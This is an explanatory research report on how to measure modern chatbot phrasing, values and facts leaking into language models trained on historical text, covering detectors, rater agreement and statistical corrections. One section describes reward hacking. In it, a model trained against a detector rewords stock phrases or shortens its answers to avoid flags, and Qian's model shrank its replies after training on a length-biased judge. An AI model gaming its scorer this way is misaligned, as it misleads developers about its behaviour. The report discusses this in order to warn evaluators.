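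The best period questions are real ones, such as readers' queries in newspapers or questions from old examination papers, because imitations by modern writers or language models may contain anachronisms. However, people who use models trained on historical text will mostly ask questions in modern English, so results for both the period and modern versions are worth reporting.

When the questions are fixed, it is useful to mask wording that an answer copies from its question. Before counting phrases, the analyst removes from each answer every run of two or more words that also appears in the question. For a likelihood score, it is better to keep the copied words in the text but leave them out of the sum, because deleting them would make the rest of the sentence harder to predict. Genuine replies that were printed with their questions should be masked in the same way.

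Masking also hides restated questions, which are a chatbot habit, so rules about openings have to run on the unmasked answer. Masking doesn't remove the question's looser influences either, since a breezy question may draw a breezy reply even if the two share no phrases.

### Why expert readers cannot set the standard

Having historians read the answers and decide which ones sound wrong may not be simpler than using a detector. The three experts in the 2025 study by Underwood and colleagues found this hard and often had to do extra research, even though they had practised and discussed the task before judging 120 answers each.

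The raters agreed on 79.4% of answers, but they called answers plausible about twice as often as implausible, so chance alone would have produced about 54% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was therefore only 0.554. The raters also judged no genuine passages in this test, so nobody knows how many real writers of 1914 they would have rejected.

In the team's second test, other experts had to pick the period source from four passages. They were right 56% of the time and chose a language model's answer in the other 66 of 149 cases. This 44% error rate is not quite a false positive rate, because the readers had to choose one passage even if several seemed genuine. Still, readers who miss the real passage that often cannot tell an analyst whether a detector's false positive rate is 1% or 3%.

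Grigorian and Yaghoobian's small test with two scholars shows that an overly suspicious reader can appear skilled at spotting generated text. One scholar correctly identified all ten passages generated by TimeCapsuleLLM, but also rejected at least four of the ten genuine Victorian ones, including an excerpt from Trollope that he called "bad writing mimicking a known cadence". Agreement between the two scholars was low (kappa = 0.271).

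Readers do not do much better when they only have to say which of two answers fits the period better. For *Chronologic*, six readers compared 90 pairs of answers, with two readers per pair. The two agreed 66.7% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, although Underwood and colleagues had deliberately included many close pairs. The benchmark's automated ranking agreed with the readers 68.9% of the time, about as often as the readers agreed with each other.

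The threshold should come from dated texts. Experts are more useful for narrower jobs, such as deciding whether the last sentence of an answer offers further help. They can also read the genuine passages that a detector flagged and work out why it flagged them.

### General AI detectors and old documents

Commercial AI detectors estimate whether a machine wrote a text. Every answer from a historical model is machine-written, so a perfect detector would flag all of them, including those in flawless Edwardian prose. These tools are unsuitable for measuring the chatbot register, but their mistakes show how old or unusual English can mislead a detector.

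Some of the best-known mistakes by AI detectors involve founding documents. Ars Technica's *Why AI detectors think the US Constitution was written by AI* (2023) describes one case. The Dallas Express reported that ZeroGPT rated the Texas Declaration of Independence of 1836 as 86.54% AI. ZeroGPT rated Sam Houston's inaugural address from the same year as 0% AI, so the age of the prose cannot be the whole explanation.

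A text's fame is a more likely cause of false positives. Early detectors often measured how predictable a text was to a language model, and treated predictable text as machine-written. Pangram, which sells a detector that works differently, ran the US Declaration of Independence through GPT-2 and found every word highly predictable, especially in the much-quoted first sentence, because GPT-2 had seen the text many times in training. A period baseline of famous works would therefore give a misleading false positive rate for any detector that relies on predictability.

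Detectors have also misjudged English unlike the text they were built on. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) recounts a test by Weixin Liang and colleagues, who ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. The average false positive rate was 61.3%, and 89 of the essays were flagged by at least one detector.

Formal writing can also cause false alarms. Smirnov (2026), in *Amplifying, Not Learning*, tested a detector whose threshold gave 1% false alarms on ordinary human text, and it flagged 56% of formal student essays. Smirnov argues that this happens because detectors largely respond to predictability, and polished formal prose is predictable. The effect on Victorian writing is hard to guess, because that writing is formal but also full of words and constructions that are rare in a modern model's training data.

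Smirnov's results offer some support for scoring text with two matched models. Scores based on one model's predictions tended to rank formal human writing as more machine-like than informal writing. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, which compare a text's predictability with a suitable norm, did not show this tendency. The two-model score also relies on a comparison, but Smirnov did not test that score or any period prose.

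The latest detectors make far fewer mistakes. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 9,687 English documents written by people, including student essays, news and fiction. Pangram 4.1 flagged none and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one, while each caught 97% of the texts written entirely by AI. These results suggest that, at least on modern writing, the best current detectors largely avoid the trade-off Smirnov described, in which reliably catching text from unfamiliar models means also flagging a lot of formal human prose.

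The evidence on older books is thinner and partly contradictory. In *Moby-Dick Failed the AI Test or the Test Failed Moby-Dick*, Brinsa (2026) divided Melville's 1851 novel into blocks, ran them through Pangram, and got a combined result of 44% AI. Brinsa warns that this figure depends on how the text was divided. In a much larger informal test, described in *Scanning for Pangram errors*, the blogger veryfineprint scanned 45 old books that did not seem to exist in digital form and ran all 2.9 million words through Pangram. It labelled one of the 8,029 segments as AI and three as AI-assisted.

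All four labels had the same cause. The blogger had used an AI program to transcribe the page images, and its output included made-up tables for blank pages, one of them in Chinese. Pangram had correctly flagged machine-written text inside genuine old books. A period reference corpus transcribed by a language model could contain similar made-up text, so an analyst should compare any flagged passage with the page image before counting it as a false alarm.

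Language models used as judges can also reason badly about dates. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a document must be human because it mentioned a date before the first language models. When it used this argument on texts that AI had written from a person's ideas, its accuracy fell from 80.3% to 35.4%. The dates may not have caused those errors, since changing every year to 2026 in 190 documents altered at most four verdicts. But a historical model's answers will often mention old dates, so an analyst who uses a language model to label them should repeat that test.

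## How are leakage rates compared across training checkpoints?

Researchers compare leakage rates by giving every checkpoint the same prompts, running the same detector on the answers, and correcting the share of answers flagged at each checkpoint for the detector's errors. The comparison can show whether a model produced chatbot phrasing before post-training and, if enough checkpoints exist, which training stage added it.

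No leakage rate for the chatbot register appears to have been published for any training stage of a historical language model. The closest evidence is a remark by Levine and colleagues that an early version of Talkie answered in lists after reinforcement learning, but they give no count. Outsiders cannot easily measure how the rate changed during Talkie's post-training, because talkie-lm lists the base and final conversational checkpoints but none in between. They could measure the total effect of post-training, but not how much of it came from the reference books, the judging or the chats with Claude.

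*Thinking Leakage* (2026) studied modern models that can answer with or without written-out reasoning, and tracked how far the reasoning style spread into answers that were supposed to do without it. The spread had reached its final level by the earliest checkpoint sampled in supervised fine-tuning, but it grew steadily throughout reinforcement learning on the model's own answers. If chatbot phrasing behaves similarly, a developer who still has the training run should save several checkpoints in the first few steps of fine-tuning and then at regular intervals during preference optimisation.

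### The same test for every checkpoint

A workable protocol has these steps:

1. Write several hundred prompts and fix their wording before reading any answers.
2. Use the same temperature, length limit and stopping rule for every checkpoint.
3. Draw several answers to each prompt, for example five.
4. Shuffle the answers from all checkpoints together and hide their origin from whoever labels them.
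5. Decide in advance whether to report flags per answer or per 1,000 words.

The temperature should be close to what users will choose. At a temperature of zero, a model always picks its most probable token, so an opening whose probability rises from 40% to 60% between checkpoints could go from never appearing to beginning every answer, which would make a small change look like a large one.

For the same total number of answers, using more prompts gives a more precise leakage rate than sampling more answers per prompt, because answers to the same prompt resemble each other. If flags on answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, 2,000 answers from 400 prompts (five each) give the same precision as about 909 independent answers. The same number of answers from 40 prompts (50 each) gives the precision of only about 127.

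The choice between a rate per answer and a rate per 1,000 words matters because post-training often changes the length of answers. If 10% of answers end with an offer of help at both checkpoints, but the average length doubles from 100 to 200 words, the rate per 1,000 words falls from 1 to 0.5. A rate per answer suits openings, closings and disclaimers, which usually occur at most once in an answer, while a rate per 1,000 words suits phrases that can recur.

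Differences in answer length can also make overall leakage rates differ between checkpoints that leak equally often at each length. Suppose a detector flags 4% of short answers and 12% of long ones at both checkpoints. If 75% of the base model's answers are short, compared with 25% of the conversational model's, their overall rates will be 6% and 10%. Giving the two length groups equal weight makes both rates 8%. The unadjusted rates are still worth reporting, since users will receive the longer answers. Cutting every answer to 100 words doesn't work well because it removes the closing offers.

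Checkpoints can also be scored on different questions if short answers are excluded. In *Chronologic*, Underwood and colleagues left answers shorter than six words out of the authenticity score and answers shorter than a sentence out of the date score, so models that gave short answers were scored on a slightly different set of questions than models that gave long ones. A researcher can avoid this by also reporting the result for prompts on which every checkpoint gave an answer long enough to score.

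### Getting a base model to answer

The prompt for a base model has to make an answer the natural continuation. One option is to imitate a newspaper column of replies to readers, with a heading, two or three genuine queries and their printed replies, then the test question and the word "Answer". The program stops generation when the model starts to write another query.

This frame makes the base model appear to leak less than it otherwise might, because the printed replies serve as examples of how to write and rarely end with an invitation to ask more. If the conversational checkpoint receives the bare question in its usual chat format, part of any difference between the two will come from the examples. *Wieszcz-XIX* avoids a similar problem by comparing its Polish base models only with modern base models, but a study of post-training has to compare base models with conversational ones.

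Testing the conversational checkpoint in both its chat format and the newspaper frame separates the effect of training from the effect of the format. Suppose the leakage rate is 1% for the base model in the newspaper frame, 4% for the conversational model in the same frame, and 8% for the conversational model in the chat format. Training then accounts for three percentage points of the increase, and the chat format accounts for the other four. Both increases should be reported, because people will use the model in the chat format.

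Testing Talkie's modern twin in the newspaper frame can show how strongly the frame itself suppresses modern phrasing. If the twin also produces almost none, a low rate for Talkie's base model in that frame is little evidence of how the model writes elsewhere. Using different examples for different prompts would keep one correspondent's style from influencing every answer.

Some of the base model's output will not be an answer. A page of scanning errors, for example, contains no offer of help, so counting it as a clean answer lowers the leakage rate. The share of non-answers needs to be reported separately.

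### Measuring how much the detector catches

A low flag rate could mean that the model has few chatbot habits or that the detector misses most of them. To tell which, the researcher needs a positive control, a set of texts known to be in the chatbot register. Modern assistants' answers to the same prompts are the obvious choice, provided the researcher didn't use those answers to build the detector. The share of them that the detector flags is its detection rate.

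Controls made from full assistant answers are easier to detect, however, because they may have a stock opening, a list and a closing offer, while a historical model's answer might contain only a faint version of one of these. A detector could catch 80% of the controls but only 40% of the faint cases. The researcher can make a harder control by adding a single stock opening or closing offer to genuine period replies. People should also label a sample of the historical model's own answers, since no artificial control will match them exactly.

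### Correcting the flag rate

Let L be the true share of answers with the chatbot register, D the detection rate and F the false positive rate. The detector flags a share D of the answers that have the register and a share F of those that don't, so

flag rate = L × D + (1 − L) × F.

Solving for L gives

L = (flag rate − F) / (D − F).

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers. As *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes, the estimator assumes that D is larger than F. If the two were equal, the detector could not distinguish assistant prose from genuine period prose, and the formula would divide by zero.

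Suppose a detector has a false positive rate of 3% and a detection rate of 80%. The flag rates below are invented.

| Checkpoint | Flag rate | Calculation | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.5% | (3.5 − 3) / (80 − 3) | 0.6% |
| Conversational model | 9% | (9 − 3) / (80 − 3) | 7.8% |

Judging by the raw rates, post-training made chatbot phrasing about two and a half times as common. After correction, the factor is about 12, because most of the flags on the base model were false alarms. The correction also increases the difference from 5.5 to 7.1 percentage points.

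The raw flag rate is too high when leakage is rare and too low when it is common. It equals the true leakage rate L when L = F / (F + 1 − D), which is 13% for this detector. A checkpoint with a true rate of 40% would have a flag rate of about 34%.

If a checkpoint's flag rate is below the false positive rate, the corrected figure is negative. A flag rate of 2% would give −1.3%. The researcher can publish the estimate as zero but should keep the negative value when averaging or subtracting, because rounding up only the negative results would bias the comparison.

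The corrected rate also inherits the uncertainty in D and F. If n is the number of answers, m₀ the number of genuine period passages and m₁ the number of positive controls, then with f for the flag rate its variance is approximately

[f(1 − f)/n + (1 − L)² × F(1 − F)/m₀ + L² × D(1 − D)/m₁] / (D − F)².

With 1,000 answers, 1,000 genuine passages and 200 controls, the 95% interval for the leakage rate is about 5.1% to 10.5% for the conversational model and zero to 2.7% for the base model. The base model may therefore have no chatbot phrasing. Lee and colleagues add adjustments that barely change these figures.

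When leakage is rare, the width of the interval depends much more on the number of genuine passages than on the number of controls. Cutting the genuine passages from 1,000 to 200 would widen the conversational model's interval to 4.1–11.5%, while cutting the controls from 200 to 50 would hardly affect it.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how to handle answers that aren't independent. It used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar, and checked the model on 164 pairs. To calculate an interval, a program drew a new random set of 82 papers 10,000 times, keeping each paper's pairs together, and redrew the error rates each time. A comparison of checkpoints would draw prompts instead of papers. The model made three false positives on 94 dissimilar pairs, which is compatible with a true false-positive rate from about 1% to 9%. That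 range would be too wide to correct a flag rate of 3.5%.

### When the detector works better on one checkpoint

The correction can show the wrong trend if the detector's error rates differ between checkpoints. Suppose the true leakage rate rises from 8% after supervised fine-tuning to 10% after preference optimisation, but the phrasing becomes subtler, so detection falls from 90% to 50%. With 3% false positives, the detector flags 10.0% of the earlier answers and 7.7% of the later ones. Correcting both figures with an assumed detection rate of 80% gives estimated leakage rates of 9.0% and 6.1%, so leakage appears to fall when it has actually risen.

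This happened in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), which compared two models on biology questions and used a third, Mistral Large, to mark their answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw marks put it 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models with the same error rates put it 33.0 points behind. Mistral Large barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The equivalent of D − F was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, and dividing by a small number enlarges any mismatch.

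Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false certainty, but the resulting interval was too wide to be useful, from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. A method called PPI++ did better. It has people label a random sample of one model's answers, then adjusts the share they find in the chatbot register using the detector's results on all of that model's answers. If people find the register in 7% of a sample, and the detector flags 8% of that sample but 9% of the full set, the estimate moves up from 7% by some fraction of the one-point gap. The fraction is smaller when the detector is less reliable, so a poor detector does little harm to the estimate. In the biology test, PPI++ got the direction right, though it put Gemma's lead at 14.9 points.

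For a historical model, it is safest to hand-label a few hundred answers from each checkpoint and report D and F for each. Fiedler recommends also reporting how much D − F differs between models, with an interval, and making a weaker claim if the difference is large. Even a difference close to zero doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. On mathematics questions, where the two models were almost equally accurate, the shared correction still made Gemma look clearly worse.

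### Pairing answers to the same prompt

Some prompts tend to produce more chatbot phrasing than others. Every checkpoint answers the same prompts, so the researcher can compare the answers prompt by prompt and remove most of this variation.

When two checkpoints each answer the same prompts once, McNemar's test can compare their leakage rates. Suppose the detector flags 14 of 400 answers from the base model and 36 of 400 from the conversational model, and eight prompts are flagged for both. Then six prompts are flagged only for the base model and 28 only for the conversational model. If training had made no difference, a prompt flagged for only one model would be equally likely to be flagged for either, and a split at least as uneven as 28 to six would occur about twice in 10,000 trials (p ≈ 0.0002). A test that ignores the pairing gives a p-value about six times as large.

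When each prompt has several answers, the researcher can calculate the share of answers flagged for each prompt at two checkpoints, then average the differences across prompts. To test the average difference, a program randomly swaps the two checkpoints' results within each prompt and recalculates the average. It repeats this thousands of times and counts how often the result is at least as large as the real average. Any confidence interval should come from resampling whole prompts, keeping each prompt's answers from all checkpoints together.

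These methods measure uncertainty about particular checkpoints, not about the training recipe, so a second run with the same data and another random seed might produce different habits. *Lüshi-1840* reports a repeated pretraining run. Its measure of how much a model's surprise rises after 1840 was 1.326 in the first run and 1.331 in the repeat, compared with 1.159 for a model whose corpus included later court records. The difference between runs was much smaller than the effect of the corpus. Preference optimisation could be less stable because it can turn a slight early preference into a dominant habit, so at least one repeat is worthwhile.

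### Estimating the modern share of a whole batch

A researcher can also estimate what share of a batch of answers resembles assistant prose without classifying each one. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) developed this approach in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* to study reviews of papers submitted to AI conferences. They treated the reviews as a mixture of human-written and model-generated text, and estimated the proportions from word frequencies.

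For a historical model, the steps would be:

1. Collect period replies, and have a modern assistant answer the same questions.
2. For each word t on a chosen list, find the share of sentences containing it in the period replies, p(t), and in the assistant's answers, q(t).
3. For each sentence x in the model's answers, use these shares to calculate its probability as period prose, P(x), and as assistant prose, Q(x). Each probability is a product with one factor for every word on the list: the word's share if the sentence contains it, and one minus that share if it doesn't.
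4. Find the value of α, between 0 and 1, that makes the whole batch most probable. This means maximising Σ log[(1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x)].

The calculation is simple with a single word. If "helpful" occurs in 1% of period sentences, 21% of assistant sentences and 3% of the model's sentences, then α is (3 − 1) / (21 − 1), or 10%. This is the same calculation as the correction for detector errors, with the word as the detector. Using hundreds of words makes the estimate much more precise, even if each word is a poor detector.

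Liang and colleagues used only adjectives, which gave steadier results than other parts of speech. They estimated that a language model had written or substantially changed 10.6% of sentences in reviews for a 2024 conference and 16.9% for one held in 2023, and found no significant sign of this in reviews for the *Nature* family of journals. They checked the method's estimates on test batches with known proportions of model-written text. Adjectives would be a poor choice for finding offers of help, and no word list can detect bullet points, so the method complements a detector of stock phrases and layout rather than replacing it.

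α is harder to interpret for a historical model than for the conference reviews, which plausibly contained some sentences by people and others by ChatGPT. A historical model writes every sentence itself, so an α of 10% could mean that one sentence in ten is strongly assistant-like or that all of them are slightly so. Its sentences may also differ from both kinds of reference text because a machine wrote them. Using the base model's own answers as the period text helps with this, because α then measures how far later checkpoints have moved from the base model towards an assistant.

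A placebo test shows how far to trust the result. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026) applied the same method to research publications from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, when the true share should have been close to zero. It also compared estimates from one pooled standard with estimates from a separate standard for each country and field. A researcher studying checkpoints could run the method on base-model answers not used to set the word frequencies, and use separate frequencies for letters, recipes and explanations. If the placebo gives an α of 4%, a rise from 3% to 5% between checkpoints is weak evidence of more leakage.

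### Talkie's style before and after post-training

The most relevant published comparison is in *Chronologic*, which tested Talkie's base and conversational checkpoints on questions that specify a date and a type of writer. Scores are out of 100, except for the error in years.

| Measure | Base | Conversational |
|---|---|---|
| Date fidelity | 54.4 | 87.7 |
| Average error, years too late | 30.2 | 12.6 |
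| Human authenticity | 32.6 | 32.1 |
| Filling gaps in a passage | 1.5 | 6.3 |
| Writing a passage or line of dialogue | 12.6 | 32.9 |
| Choosing the genuine missing text by its probability | 39.5 | 37.4 |

Judging by the first two rows, post-training with Claude moved Talkie's prose closer to the right period. The 95% intervals for date fidelity are far apart, at 50.0 to 59.3 and 82.4 to 92.4, so chance is not a plausible explanation. This does not necessarily mean that post-training made the model less modern.

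A more likely explanation is that the conversational model follows the stated date more closely. A base model asked for a passage from 1850 may instead produce prose typical of its training text, which probably comes mostly from later decades. About two-thirds of the questions concern 1881 to 1930, so the average target is probably near 1890. An average error of 30 years would place the base model's prose around 1920, and the conversational model's smaller error would place its prose around 1900. Talkie's corpus covers both dates, so neither error requires modern influence.

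The last row of the table supports this reading, because that test involves no writing. Talkie's score on it fell slightly after post-training, though a better sense of period style should have raised it. A similar score for longer passages fell from 24.9 to 23.8. The improvement appears only when the model has to follow an instruction and write.

Underwood and colleagues also do not describe how they prompted the base model, and the prompts may explain some of its poor results. Its score of 1.5 for filling gaps suggests that it often failed to do the task at all.

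Researchers could test this directly by asking both checkpoints the same questions with the date changed to 1850 or 1920, or left out. If the estimated date of the conversational model's prose followed the stated date and the base model's didn't, better instruction-following would explain the gain. Underwood and colleagues ran a similar test on GPT-5.4, giving it questions with the wrong dates and writers attached. Its scores fell by 6 to 14 points, which shows that it was using the dates and writers it was given.

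None of these scores measures the leakage rate for the chatbot register, because neither style judge learned to recognise it. A model could become much better at matching the style of 1880 while learning to end every answer with an offer of help.

### Talkie's knowledge of later events

Luo and colleagues measured leakage of facts at different training stages by putting the 1,744 questions of their event test, HISTORY-EVENT, to base and conversational checkpoints of Talkie and TypewriterLM. The counts below are calculated from their rounded percentages under the looser marking scheme. The last column gives a model's surprise at events after its cutoff divided by its surprise at earlier ones.

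| Checkpoint | Earlier events recalled | Later events known | Surprise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, base | 63 of 719 (8.8%) | 3 of 1,025 (0.3%) | 1.41 |
| Talkie, conversational | 383 of 719 (53.3%) | 9 of 1,025 (0.9%) | 1.42 |
| TypewriterLM, base | 35 of 576 (6.1%) | 5 of 1,168 (0.4%) | 1.30 |
| TypewriterLM, small training set | 118 of 576 (20.5%) | 3 or 4 of 1,168 (0.3%) | 1.30 |
| TypewriterLM, large training set | 117 of 576 (20.3%) | 7 of 1,168 (0.6%) | 1.32 |

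Talkie's factual leakage tripled during post-training, but only from three events to nine. Whether chance could explain the rise depends on how many events the base and conversational models share. McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.03 if all three of the base model's events are among the conversational model's nine, and about 0.15 if the two sets don't overlap. Luo and colleagues used this test for several of their other comparisons but not for this one, and the totals alone don't show how much the sets overlap.

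The marking could also account for much of the rise. The looser scheme gives credit for any correct detail beyond those in the question, so a lucky guess can count. If the judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, wrongly credited one answer in 200, that would add about five events to Talkie's total. Under the stricter scheme, which also requires the right year, both of Talkie's checkpoints scored 0.0%.

Even if the rise is real, post-training may not have taught Talkie anything about the years after 1930. Its recall of earlier events rose sixfold over the same stages because it had learned to answer questions. If it had picked up a few later facts in pretraining, learning to answer questions would have helped it recall more of those too. The chats with Claude could have added some facts, but the surprise ratio, which doesn't depend on the ability to answer, barely changed.

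## Does a clean score show that a model is free of modern influence?

A clean score shows that a model's answers contain little of what the detector measures, but the model may still be influenced by modern text. Even a model trained on the modern web can get a clean score. When Underwood and colleagues scored models for human authenticity in *Chronologic*, a fine-tuned version of the commercial model GPT-4.1 did far better than Talkie, which was trained on almost no text written after 1930.

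### A better score without a better model

Fine-tuning changed GPT-4.1's style much more than its grasp of the period.

| Measure | GPT-4.1 | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Human authenticity | 11.9 | 88.4 |
| Date fidelity | 65.8 | 98.9 |
| Average error, years too late | 27.5 | 2.9 |
| Writing a passage or line of dialogue | 44.0 | 53.8 |
| Knowledge and inference | 68.9 | 62.7 |
| Filling gaps in a passage | 65.6 | 38.9 |

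The drop in gap-filling is far too large to be chance, but the smaller drop in knowledge might be. The writing score rose by 9.8 points, just short of the 11 that Underwood and colleagues treat as significant. By their calibration, a reader comparing the two models' answers to a random question would prefer the fine-tuned model's about 55% of the time. Authenticity rose sevenfold while writing improved only slightly, which helps explain why the team advises against giving the authenticity score much weight.

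The team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on examples from 160 volumes, 16 for each decade, that neither style judge had been trained on, so the high score did not come from training on the judge's own books. GPT-4.1 seems to have learned general features of period prose, which the judges also measure, but it retained what it had learned from the modern web.

Other evidence supports this. Expert readers in the 2025 study by Underwood and colleagues could often tell a fine-tuned model's output from a genuine source. *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery* (2026) reports that models trained from scratch on period text stay within period boundaries better than fine-tuned modern models do.

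A developer could make a historical model look clean in a similar way. A final round of fine-tuning on replies without offers of help or bullet points would probably remove most of these features from the model's output. The model might still retain other things it had learned from a modern judge, such as which questions deserve a cautious answer.

### Why a detector used in training stops being a fair test

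A detector's score for an answer combines the quality it is meant to measure, Q, with the detector's own error, E. Suppose a developer generates many answers, keeps those with the best scores and trains the model on them. The chosen answers will tend to have a high Q, but they will also tend to have errors in their favour. If Q and E are independent and both follow bell curves, the share of the improvement in score that is real is

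Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(E)),

where Var is the variance among the answers. If the two variances are equal, half of the improvement is an illusion. Training on the chosen answers then teaches the model to produce the errors as well as the quality.

If the score comes from a phrase list, for example, the model could replace "I'd be happy to help" with "It will afford me pleasure to assist you". This would remove the flag but not the habit of offering help. The model could also write shorter answers, which are less likely to contain a listed phrase.

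Qian (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, ran into both problems when trying to make a small model's Chinese essays sound less like a chatbot's. One rule scored essays by how closely their rhythm, when read aloud by a program, matched that of human writing. Choosing essays by this rule lowered their average distance to human writing from 2.28 to 1.71. But in blind comparisons, people preferred the better-scoring essay in only 8 of 16 pairs, and a language-model judge chose it in 9. Sixteen pairs can reveal only a very strong preference, so the rule may still have improved the essays slightly.

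Qian then trained the model directly on the language-model judge's preferences. The judge had chosen the shorter text in 68% of the pairs on which its verdict was consistent. After training on 240 such pairs, the model wrote a median of 75 characters in reply to prompts that asked for about 300. A length check planned in advance caught the problem. A corrected version scored 77% against the original model on new prompts, with ties counting as half. However, this test was not independent, because the same model had judged it and supplied the training preferences.

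A developer should set aside one detector before training begins so that it remains a fair test. It should use different period authors, different examples of assistant prose and preferably a different method from the training detector, because two detectors built from the same phrase list will make the same mistakes. If measured leakage falls from 12% to 2% on the training detector but only from 12% to 7% on the held-back one, about half of the apparent improvement came from the training detector's errors.

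A held-back detector also loses its value if a developer consults it too often. Suppose 20 versions of a model all have a true leakage rate of 8%, and each measured rate varies by chance with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The lowest measured rate will be about 6.1% on average. A developer who picks that version and publishes its score has used the held-back detector for selection, even though no model trained on it. Testing the chosen version again on new prompts gives a fairer figure.

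### Prose that is too old

Leading commercial models now have the opposite fault as well. When someone tells GPT-6 to write as if in 1884, *Chronologic*'s date judge usually places the result within four years of that date. But Underwood and colleagues find that such models exaggerate whatever in old prose differs most from present-day norms, such as with misplaced "thees and thous" and excessively pious women. The team call this effect "Wardour Street", an old name for sham-antique English, after a London street once known for its antique dealers.

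A search for modern phrases cannot detect pastiche. The date judge can detect prose that sounds too early, but it gives only one estimate per passage, so a misplaced "thou" could offset a modern phrase in the next sentence. This may partly explain why GPT-6-Astra scored so well for date fidelity while still writing pastiche.

A test can catch misplaced words by looking for overuse of old words as well as new ones. Suppose "thee" or "thou" appears in 12 of 200 lines of the model's dialogue and in 2 of 200 lines of dialogue from novels of the same decade. A difference this large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. The novels need to match the model's prompts in subject, since Quakers and people at prayer did say "thee".

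Other pastiche contains no suspicious words. One *Chronologic* question asks what *The Theosophical Forum*, a religious magazine, might have published in 1903 about the soul after death. The genuine answer simply states the belief that the personality "retreats within the body". A wrong answer that appears to be machine-written begins "According to Theosophical doctrine". The doctrine is right and the words are old enough, but the phrase is one an outsider would use to explain the religion, because a believer writing for other believers had no reason to attribute the idea to Theosophy.

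A machine-written passage can even be too good. In answer to a question about coastal guns in 1861, Claude Opus 5 wrote a paragraph that the automated judge ranked almost level with one of the two genuine passages. The benchmark's editors could fault it only for condensing the whole argument, as if someone had worked backwards to an ideal paragraph.

A model pretrained only on old text has less reason to caricature old writing, but it could still learn a modern model's pastiche of that writing in post-training, as Mr. Chatterbox may have done. A detector of chatbot phrasing would then give it a clean score despite the modern influence.

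### Modern judgments in period words

Grigorian and Yaghoobian observe that present-day models imitate nineteenth-century diction while keeping modern scientific, political and ethical assumptions. A historical model could acquire some of those assumptions in post-training. In an invented example, a user asks such a model whether a servant may contradict her mistress, and it replies, "There is much to be urged upon either side, and each household must judge for itself." A detector would flag no phrase in that reply, but if every conduct manual the analyst has collected tells the servant to stay silent, the even-handedness is probably modern.

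Luo and colleagues, who made TypewriterLM, list post-1913 social values among the kinds of leakage that their tests could miss. They write that such values are hard to detect because a researcher has to draw out specific answers and then judge them. The experts in the 2025 study had trouble with such judgments, including the question "How ethnocentric is ethnocentric enough to be plausible for 1914?"

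A test of values should score a model's judgments and ignore their wording. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Time Machine Experiments*, which tested Talkie and GPT-5.5. They turned 12 old survey questions into unfinished sentences, such as one about a married woman taking a paid job when her husband can support her. Each model completed every sentence 25 times with a one-word judgment and a reason.

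Talkie and GPT-5.5 took opposite sides on 10 of the 12 subjects. Talkie called marriage between people of different races "unsuccessful", because "differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". GPT-5.5 avoided taking a side in 94 of its 300 initial answers, so Yakura and colleagues had to restrict it to two options. This reluctance to take sides is a chatbot habit, and a test of a model's verdicts can measure it directly even when the wording is old-fashioned.

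These results show that Talkie's moral verdicts differ from a modern assistant's, but they are weaker evidence that its verdicts match those of 1930. Talkie's verdicts matched the oldest available poll on five of the eight subjects that came from Gallup surveys, and coin flips would do at least that well 36% of the time. The polls were also taken after Talkie's cutoff. Because the team chose contested subjects, including some on which opinion had shifted a great deal, the difference on ten out of 12 probably overstates how often the two models' verdicts would differ in general.

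It is also unclear whether the test measures any effect of post-training, because the paper describes the historical model as instruction-tuned in one place and as having no instruction tuning in another. Running the same sentences through Talkie's base and conversational checkpoints would show whether post-training changed the verdicts. If the conversational version's verdicts had moved towards GPT-5.5's, modern values would have leaked in, regardless of the phrase counts.

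Chatbot phrasing, in turn, reveals little about a model's values. A model could answer a question about marriage with three bullet points on a wife's duty to obey, then add "I hope this helps". The bullet points and closing line would suggest that modern text or a modern judge had influenced its training, even though the advice itself came from the old books.

Some researchers treat period prejudice as a sign that a model has learned its sources faithfully. *Wieszcz-XIX* reports that two models trained on pre-1918 Polish, given a headline about "the Jewish question in Galicia", continued it as a newspaper column of the time. The smaller model repeated the hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness, and the larger one invented population statistics that contradicted each other. The paper argues that suppressing such text would make the models less useful to historians.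 Given a neutral opening for a news report, the larger model wrote a birth notice. A lack of prejudice in answers to neutral questions is therefore not evidence that modern values have leaked in.

Luo and colleagues plan to add safety warnings and guardrails to future releases, because larger historical models could do more harm. These guardrails would be a deliberate modern influence. If they make a model refuse some questions, researchers will need to count the refusals separately. Otherwise, the remaining answers will make the period look more tolerant than it was.

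### Is some anachronism unavoidable?

Underwood and colleagues suggested in 2025 that anachronism "may be in some sense unavoidable" in a model that people can talk to, because no authentic conversation exists between someone from 1914 and a questioner from the twenty-first century. Whether developers teach a historical model to converse or a modern one to imitate the past, they have to decide how such an exchange should go. The team therefore expects some compromise between authenticity and fluent conversation.

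In *Chronologic*, Underwood and colleagues draw on the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer, who argued that people understand the past when their present outlook meets that of the past, not by reconstructing the past free of contamination. He called this meeting a fusion of horizons. Underwood and colleagues conclude that historical models "will have to lose some of their purity" to talk to us. They think the first convincing historical chatbots may come from models that know about the present and reflect on how it differs from the past, since reasoning models can often spot the flaws in their own imitations.

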